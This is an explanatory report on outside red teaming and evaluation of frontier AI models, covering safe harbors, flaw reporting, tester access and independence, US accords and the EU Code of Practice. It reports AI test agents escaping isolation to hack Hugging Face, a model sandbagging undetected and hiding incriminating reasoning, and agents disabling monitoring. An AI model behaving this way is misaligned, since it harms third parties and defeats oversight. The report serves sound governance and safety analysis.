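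A company's promise not to sue does not protect testers from criminal prosecution. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly getting a model to generate certain images is a crime in some jurisdictions, whatever the reason. They therefore urge governments to provide clear rules and, where appropriate, legal protection for responsible testing.

Britain has since started to do this. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explained that the law either blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried. Developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

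The government responded with a "technology testing defence" against the relevant criminal charges. The defence depends on authorization from the Secretary of State, who can permit a person or organization to test, attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw the authorization. Regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister assuring the House of Lords that testing would have "strict mandatory operational safeguards."

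The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, 2026, creates a new offense of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, ministers can let relevant organizations possess such generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what they can do, but the Act does not itself authorize any tester. The new offense was not in force when the Act became law, and *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWF, reports that only some of the Act's provisions took effect on June 29.

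A strict permit system is easy to defend for this material because every successful test may produce an illegal image. It also lets a minister, rather than the company, choose the tester, so a charity could in principle test a model over its developer's objections. However, the minister can refuse, and the memorandum does not provide for a parliamentary vote on individual authorizations.

### The safe harbor proposal

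Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. One, a legal safe harbor, would commit a company not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorized under computer-crime law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

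The technical safe harbor deals with account bans, which a promise not to sue would not prevent. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offer an open appeals process, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, avoid harming users or systems, and keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Both promises would cover any output that the usage policy forbids, including harmful advice and hate speech. The safe harbors that some companies already had were much narrower, covering traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether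 a researcher had acted in good faith. The paper treated this as the most important thing to change, with reason, because it let a company embarrassed by a finding decide whether the person who found it deserved protection.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). That June, three of the paper's authors took the case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), which argued that without independent research nobody knows whether the systems in use are safe. In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies had agreed to encourage outsiders to discover and report "issues and vulnerabilities," yet their terms of service still prohibited much of that work.

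### Could attackers pose as researchers?

Companies have reason to worry that a criminal could claim to be doing research. For example, someone caught seeking instructions for making a nerve agent could say he was testing the company's safeguards.

The legal promise would do very little for a man planning a chemical attack. It depends on what a person does, not on who they claim to be, and he would have to show afterwards that he had followed the rules. If he kept the model's instructions and told nobody, he would have no protection. He could report the flaw and secretly keep the instructions, and the company might never know, but he could do the same today. The threat of a lawsuit over terms of service is unlikely to deter him. It mainly deters researchers, who have jobs and reputations to lose.

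The worry applies more strongly to the technical promise, because closing an account can stop an attack in progress, while a later investigation cannot take back instructions the model has already given. If staff had hesitated to ban the man because he might be a researcher, the promise would have made the attack easier. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty, and offer two ways to deal with it.

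One proposal is to review applicants in advance. Universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, would vouch for applicants and give them access through traceable keys. The institution would be responsible for any misuse, which would give it a reason to screen out impostors. The University of Michigan already acts as a similar go-between for research on Meta's social media data. The proposal acknowledges that companies could choose only a few partners or leave out critical ones. A campaign group like CCDH might struggle to find a sponsor.

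The other approach is to review suspensions afterwards. The company could still suspend a suspicious account at once, but it would have to hear an appeal, explain its decision and restore the account if it belonged to a genuine researcher. Someone posing as a researcher would gain only the right to appeal. The drawback is that honest researchers may be locked out while they wait. Neither approach requires the company to turn off the model's safeguards for anyone.

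The company's worry about impostors therefore justifies vetting testers for the most dangerous subjects, where a single answer could do great harm. It is a poor reason to refuse all protection to someone checking whether a chatbot gives diet plans to 13-year-olds, because an impostor running that test would learn only what any teenager with an account could already find out.

### One flaw, many companies

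Even with protection from lawsuits and bans, a researcher needs to know where to send a finding. At the October 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, contrasted AI with conventional security testing, which has settled rules about whom to tell and when. A flaw in a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products affects all of them, and the researcher may not know who they are. The same attack may also work on other developers' models.

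*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a plan that the two wrote with 32 others. Researchers would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, the paper also recommends measuring how often they appear in response to relevant prompts. CCDH's count of 638 out of 1,200 is such a measure, and it is more useful to an engineer than a single alarming transcript.

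The reports would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them to every affected party, including developers, app makers and government agencies. After a delay, the public would see them too. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time. Many companies now offer only an email address for reports. They would instead set up reporting systems that allow people to submit flaws anonymously and discuss the repair. Companies would also pay "flaw bounties" for safety problems as well as security ones.

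The plan would help a company that wants to fix its model. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the center would distribute reports and manage their timing, but it would not order repairs. Publication would remain the main pressure on an unwilling company, so delaying publication would also delay that pressure. Temporary secrecy is sensible for a trick that unlocks weapons advice, but if any child can trigger a failure with a plain question, 90 days of silence would protect the company's reputation more than it would protect children.

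### Who has adopted protections

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. OpenAI still frames its main disclosure page around "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws." In February 2025, several of the same authors concluded in a brief for Stanford HAI that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice now also make a promise to good-faith evaluators.

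The closest thing to a common standard is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026), a business that sells testing services, launched on January 20, 2026. Customers that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if others sue them. The safe harbor covers safety failures and unintended outputs as well as security flaws.

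HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, follows the 2024 proposal on the most important point, that a company should not decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in the field. The company may not withdraw protection afterwards, and extortion does not count as research.

HackerOne's older safe harbor for conventional security research is on by default in new programs, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not expand the list of systems that a company allows people to test. The AI safe harbor covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A firm that builds a homework helper on another developer's model can therefore protect people who test the helper, but cannot stop that developer from banning them. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but does not name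 any company that has adopted the AI safe harbor.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside research on their models. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and Anthropic tells researchers not to reveal one publicly without notice from the company. It says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. This arrangement is normal for security flaws, but a watchdog that agreed to it before warning parents about a chatbot would give the company a say over when the public finds out, which is the watchdog's strongest means of pressure.

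## Testing by outsiders whom AI companies invite

Testers whom an AI company invites have permission to attack its model, and they usually see the model before the public does. In return, the company chooses them, sets their deadline and often has some control over what they publish. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, is a useful example because two of the outside groups that tested it have published details of their work.

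### How OpenAI commissioned tests of GPT-6 Astra

The developer first decides which risks need an outside opinion and whom to ask. Outsiders can add expertise, check the developer's own tests, or examine the same question by different methods, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's members decide for themselves when to call in outsiders and how deep the work should go. Their choice is limited because the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI's testers for Astra included SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses what models can do in biology, and Irregular, which measures how well models can hack.

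The two sides then sign a contract. OpenAI said in September 2026 that they should agree on scope and access before testing begins. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar testers from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies ask this of most firms they work with. But the confidential information may also be the evidence that a model is dangerous. A person who has dealt with the companies told Reuters that this leads to arguments and redactions.

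The company also decides which version of the model to provide. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, SecureBio received both a launch candidate, which stood in for the product customers would get, and a "railfree" variant, which lacked the usual guardrails. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for both. The launch candidate scored higher than every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge tests. The railfree variant found a way past some of the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use in practice.

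Outside testers usually have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. It ended up with four days. In its disclosure, SecureBio noted that independent evaluators often need at least 20 business days under AEF-1, a standard for outside testing from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blamed the rush on the companies, which he said "have all the bargaining power."

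After the testers write their report, the company reviews it. OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval rights over whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and the testers may disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With a new firm, it reserves the right to comment on the report and approve it. New evaluators therefore have less control over their reports than returning ones, though they may also have fewer ties to the company.

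Finally, the company publishes a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and often mentions outside results, though it may give few details of how testers reached them. Some testers also publish on their own websites, which helped readers judge Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can compare that with OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which rates the model's cyber capabilities "Critical," meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. SecureBio's disclosure is just as useful, because a line in a system card about outside biology testing could look the same after four days' work as after twenty.

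### What more access lets a tester find

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. The table applies the first two to the kinds of access a company might offer.

| What the tester gets | What it can reveal | What the developer risks |
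|---|---|---|
| The public product, after release | Failures that customers may meet; safeguards can hide what the model is able to do | Very little |
| Queries before release ("black box"), sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Dangerous answers and ways around safeguards, while the developer can still act | Little |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | The most that the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | A dishonest tester could use it for a real attack |
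| Some internal data ("grey box"), such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | More precise measurements | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Full internal access ("white box"), including the ability to train the model further | Abilities that do not appear in its answers | Theft of the model or tampering with it |
| Internal test results, training data and details of safeguards | Blind spots in the developer's own tests; false or exaggerated safety claims | Trade secrets and a guide for attackers |

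Access to a version without safeguards matters a great deal to outside testers of a model like Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* says the public version will not build working demonstrations of software exploits, so someone who tested only that version would learn about its refusals and much less about how well the model can build exploits.

Internal access matters most when a model's answers are misleading. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. A tester who saw only the answers might mistake the poor score for a lack of ability. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models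 for deceptive behavior, and AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, jointly called for internal ("white-box") access because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

How much a tester gains from deeper access to a model depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make, and their size. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. In detecting lies by language models, the main gain came from access to one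 hidden layer (an internal processing stage), and access to further layers added little.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to give testers deeper access to its model could offer more queries or computing power instead. This seems sensible for checks on discrimination but less convincing for dangerous capabilities, which their study did not test. Two of their three experiments also used small models built for the study. They cite an earlier exercise in which developers planted a hidden objective in a model. A team that received the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only send queries did not.

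### Protecting the company's secrets and the tester's

Companies object that any outsider with deeper access could leak information, a concern Charnock and colleagues take seriously. A tester who learns how a safety filter works could reveal how to defeat it, and one who works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Companies also need staff to supervise testers, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

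Most of the proposed safeguards are ordinary security practice. The company can let testers run their analysis through an interface it controls, so that they can study the model's internal activity without holding a copy of the weights. It can also record what testers do, give them temporary accounts that close automatically, and show them sensitive documents in a supervised room. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the London defense institute RUSI, matches seven kinds of risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Some of the risks, such as stolen login details and access that continues after the work has ended, would be familiar to any business that hires contractors.

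Security is therefore a strong reason not to hand over a model's weights, since a company cannot undo their theft, but a much weaker reason to deny SecureBio another three weeks with the same version of Astra. Longer tests do take staff time and may delay a release, but those are commercial reasons, and the company should present them as such.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret. A developer that sees them can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a better score will then no longer mean a safer model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect testers' secrets especially badly and considers cryptography and special hardware as remedies. There has been some progress since. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to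 three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." But Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that keep each side's data from the other, still require everyone to be online at once, and that privacy tools in general need to handle large computations more efficiently.

### Rerunning a company's own tests

A developer's published results would be more credible if outsiders could repeat its tests and get the same results. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this in principle but explains in its report that an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, which is often hard to arrange. Assessors more commonly rerun only the tests whose results look surprising, matter most for safety or fall close to a danger threshold. Even then, the results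 may differ slightly because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

Charnock and colleagues would also require companies to let testers keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it, which companies could do fairly easily. Without that access, nobody can go back and check whether a company published only its best runs. The final product can also differ from the version testers saw. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government tester, could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

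Reproducing a company's test result doesn't show whether the result was good enough. The company's safety framework is supposed to set that standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" without specifying how to measure severity, and phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. An outside tester could therefore reproduce a company's score and still be unable to tell whether the company had broken its promise.

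Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the task for which red teaming is best suited. Seven of the 12 scored zero even on involving internal auditors. The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more than it has written down. The benchmark is also demanding for such a young industry, but inexperience does not fully explain the low scores. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

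*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding proposal, would have outsiders verify companies' safety claims and examine their practices as well as their models. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. According to the proposal, independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information are standard in older industries but missing from even the best current AI assessments.

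### Who pays, and who gets invited back

In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California legislature, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wonders what they leave out of their reports to keep their access and contracts. In the same piece, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares AI evaluation to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted. An AI company that chooses and pays its own evaluator could do the same.

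Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool, which would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. With a pool, an evaluator's next fee would no longer depend on a favorable report, which would help most where testing is a commercial service.

A funding pool would do less for an organization such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best-known nonprofit evaluators. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of the people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR deserves credit for publishing this, but its disclosures show that a company can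 reward or punish an evaluator without paying it. A pool would also need a rule that someone other than the company assigns the evaluator and guarantees its access.

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluators would come from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and it could lose that deal as well as the evaluation contract if it published a damaging report. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest.

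AEF-1 is the main attempt to set common rules on such conflicts. Its questions cover the conditions of a test and the evaluator's interests, and several organizations have adopted it voluntarily. SecureBio applies an expanded version to every assessment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the standard is inadequate because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the ties of the Forum's 12 member organizations to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

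Requiring a gap between jobs, or fuller disclosure by donors, could address several of these complaints. Banning all past ties would be a mistake, because the field is so small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers, and he is surely right. Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. An evaluator can disclose that pressure, as METR did, but only a change in who controls access would remove it.

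### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California later alleged in a court complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI acknowledged that the models were running with reduced safeguards and had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

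The agents in the attack escaped from a test that OpenAI was running itself. This complicates the argument about security, because companies tend to treat outside testers as the people who might let something dangerous escape.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, to investigate how its agents hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they published a 91-page analysis on August 26, alongside OpenAI's 37-page account. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

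The researchers won some concessions. OpenAI extended a planned two-day visit to six days over three visits, and on the last visit it provided a more complete set of transcripts after the researchers had pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that their decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by a worry that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. Bauer-Kahan's concern therefore applied in practice, even to two nonprofits that wanted to publish a frank report.

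On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accused the company of misleading the public about the safety of its testing, in breach of the state's unfair competition law, and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

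Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents." The figure comes from OpenAI, which according to the complaint told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

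Bonta also cites OpenAI's own publications, including its report in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Published findings are supposed to lead to consequences like this, but the lawsuit may also make a company's lawyers more cautious about the next report, whether staff or outsiders write it. That is a good reason not to leave publication to the company's discretion.

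### The researchers' letter and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Researchers responded on September 18 with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people had signed it by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Rumman Chowdhury and Miranda Bogen, whose work on public red teaming and auditing was discussed earlier.

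The letter asks for five things:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators should control their own reports. AI companies should not own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.
2. **Several evaluators.** Each company should embed more than one organization, covering different risks, and let them say where they disagree.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited review, in which the company may remove only material such as trade secrets, private data and security details. They should also be able to speak directly to the board.
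4. **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering report should not lead to a lawsuit or the loss of funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar work can see, and talk to staff one on one.

Many of the signatories run evaluation organizations and would benefit from more work on better terms, but several of the terms address problems that had already occurred. METR and Redwood did not have access to a model they needed to question, and Accenture's other business with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the first condition. The letter calls for rules of this kind to become standard and enforceable, but it does not settle who would choose the evaluators.

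Eleven days later, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and has four layers. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the safeguards. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company deals with the problems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a line suggesting that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

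The accord is clearer than the 2023 White House commitments about who should receive the findings and who should act on them. A board can dismiss executives and delay a product, so it could be a forum in Bovens's sense, but it also has a duty to protect the company's commercial interests. Trump called the accord "morally binding." It does not specify how the outside reviews should work, which left the companies and evaluators to negotiate the terms.

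Those negotiations soon ran into difficulty. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, although both companies' leaders had publicly supported editorial independence. By October 8, Anthropic's position had apparently softened in some of the talks. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second idea would limit leaks, but in a field of a few dozen organizations it would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

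Employees may also have reason to be careful around evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. The researchers' letter calls for candid conversations between evaluators and staff, but its protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators.

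## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

Outside review is a voluntary commitment under the White House accord, but a company that skips it in the European Union may be breaking the law. The EU's AI Act sets rules for developers of foundation models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. But the Act requires less outside testing than EU officials sometimes suggest.

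### Must the testers be outsiders?

Article 55 of the Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk," the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The Commission can also designate models. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists four extra duties for developers of these models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing risks, dealing with serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity.

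Red teaming comes under the first duty. The developer must conduct and document "adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks, but Article 55 does not specify who should do the testing. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes that precede the articles) mentions both internal and independent external testing, "as appropriate." A developer that used only its own staff could therefore reasonably argue that it had complied with the Act.

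Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her interpretation matters because the AI Office decides whom to investigate. But the explicit requirement to use outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the Act.

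Outside testing was arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the Code, according to interface, a European think tank that defended such testing against growing industry opposition. The final version, published on July 10, 2025, kept the measure but allowed exceptions.

### What signatories promise before a release

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Before putting such a model on the market, the developer must identify its systemic risks, analyze each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. The analysis must include state-of-the-art evaluations. Red teaming is one suggested method, along with question sets, simulations and "human uplift studies," which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task. Some of the testing must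 be open-ended, to find unexpected behavior.

The Code requires developers to bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" in addition to running their own evaluations (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, these evaluators need relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The institute adds that a developer can do without them if it has already shown that its model is comparably safe to another, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

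The evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time, which for most risks could be at least 20 business days, according to an example in the Code. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI has signed the Code. The example is not a fixed minimum, but OpenAI would have to explain why four days were enough.

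The developer also sets the standard for acceptable risk by defining its own "risk tiers," which must be measurable and mostly describe what the model can do. It must explain why a model in a given tier is acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. Although the company still makes the judgment, this wording is much firmer than the "may consider" that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' frameworks.

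### An exception at work

Suppose a developer wants to release a large model and a cheaper, smaller one, both above the threshold. Outside evaluators have tested the large model's ability to hack and to help with biological weapons, and the developer has judged both risks acceptable. It now wants to release the small model without paying for another round of testing.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, illustrates the exception for comparable models with three Anthropic models. If the company can demonstrate that Opus, the largest, is safe, and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has very little left to do on the smaller two.

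The Code applies the exception to one risk at a time. In biology, the small model scores below the large one and has the same safeguards, so the developer has a good case for not hiring outsiders. But the developer trained the small model intensively on programming, and it hacks better than the large one. The exception therefore doesn't cover hacking, and the developer must find outside evaluators for that risk.

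In its report to the AI Office, the developer would have to explain why the large model is a suitable point of comparison and why the small one is at least similarly safe in biology. It would not need the office's approval before the launch, and it would not have to give outside researchers free access to the small model to study biological risks. If the exception covered every risk, the developer would not have to publish a summary of its report, so the public might never learn that it had claimed the exception.

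The exception is sensible in principle, because the few evaluation organizations should spend their time on the models that can do the most damage. Its weakness is that the developer makes the comparison itself, in a document that few people outside the AI Office will read in full.

The other exception, for developers that cannot find an evaluator, is easier to abuse. Evaluators often get little notice of a release, so a developer can qualify for the exception by contacting them too late. The developer must justify this exception to the AI Office too, and the office should first ask when the developer began looking.

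### The report to the AI Office

Each model needs a Safety and Security Model Report, which contains far more than a typical system card. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which they would no longer be, and explain whether and how the external evaluators' findings influenced its decision. The report must include all evaluation results that help explain the risks and describe how each test was run and scored. It must also include at least five examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The examples must be chosen at random, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best ones.

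In the report, the developer must also describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, or have the evaluators tell the AI Office directly. It must explain why it chose them and attach any reports they have written, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. Under these rules, the AI Office would learn of a four-day test even if the company's system card left it out.

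The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The developer must normally deliver it by the day the model goes on the market. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim version explaining why the risks are acceptable. The office could therefore receive detailed test results three weeks after the model's public release. Developers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information from it.

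### Promises to researchers after release

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market. The evaluators get the most capable public version, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not train their models on the evaluators' questions or the resulting answers without the evaluators' permission, so the evaluators can reuse the same test on the next model.

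The Code also contains a safe harbor, in which the developer promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. This covers lawsuits and account bans, the two threats that Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to give up. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

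That limit is better than an open-ended duty to coordinate with the company. But the promise protects "the independent external evaluators," which most naturally means evaluators the company has accepted. It probably would not help the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers posed as teenagers and never applied. Diet plans for children with eating disorders may also fall outside the systemic risks the chapter covers.

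### The argument over "appropriate" access

The Code calls for "appropriate" access. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through "best practices, the state of the art," or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. They propose matching the definition's three phrases to three levels of access, from simple queries to full internal access, but this is not an official reading.

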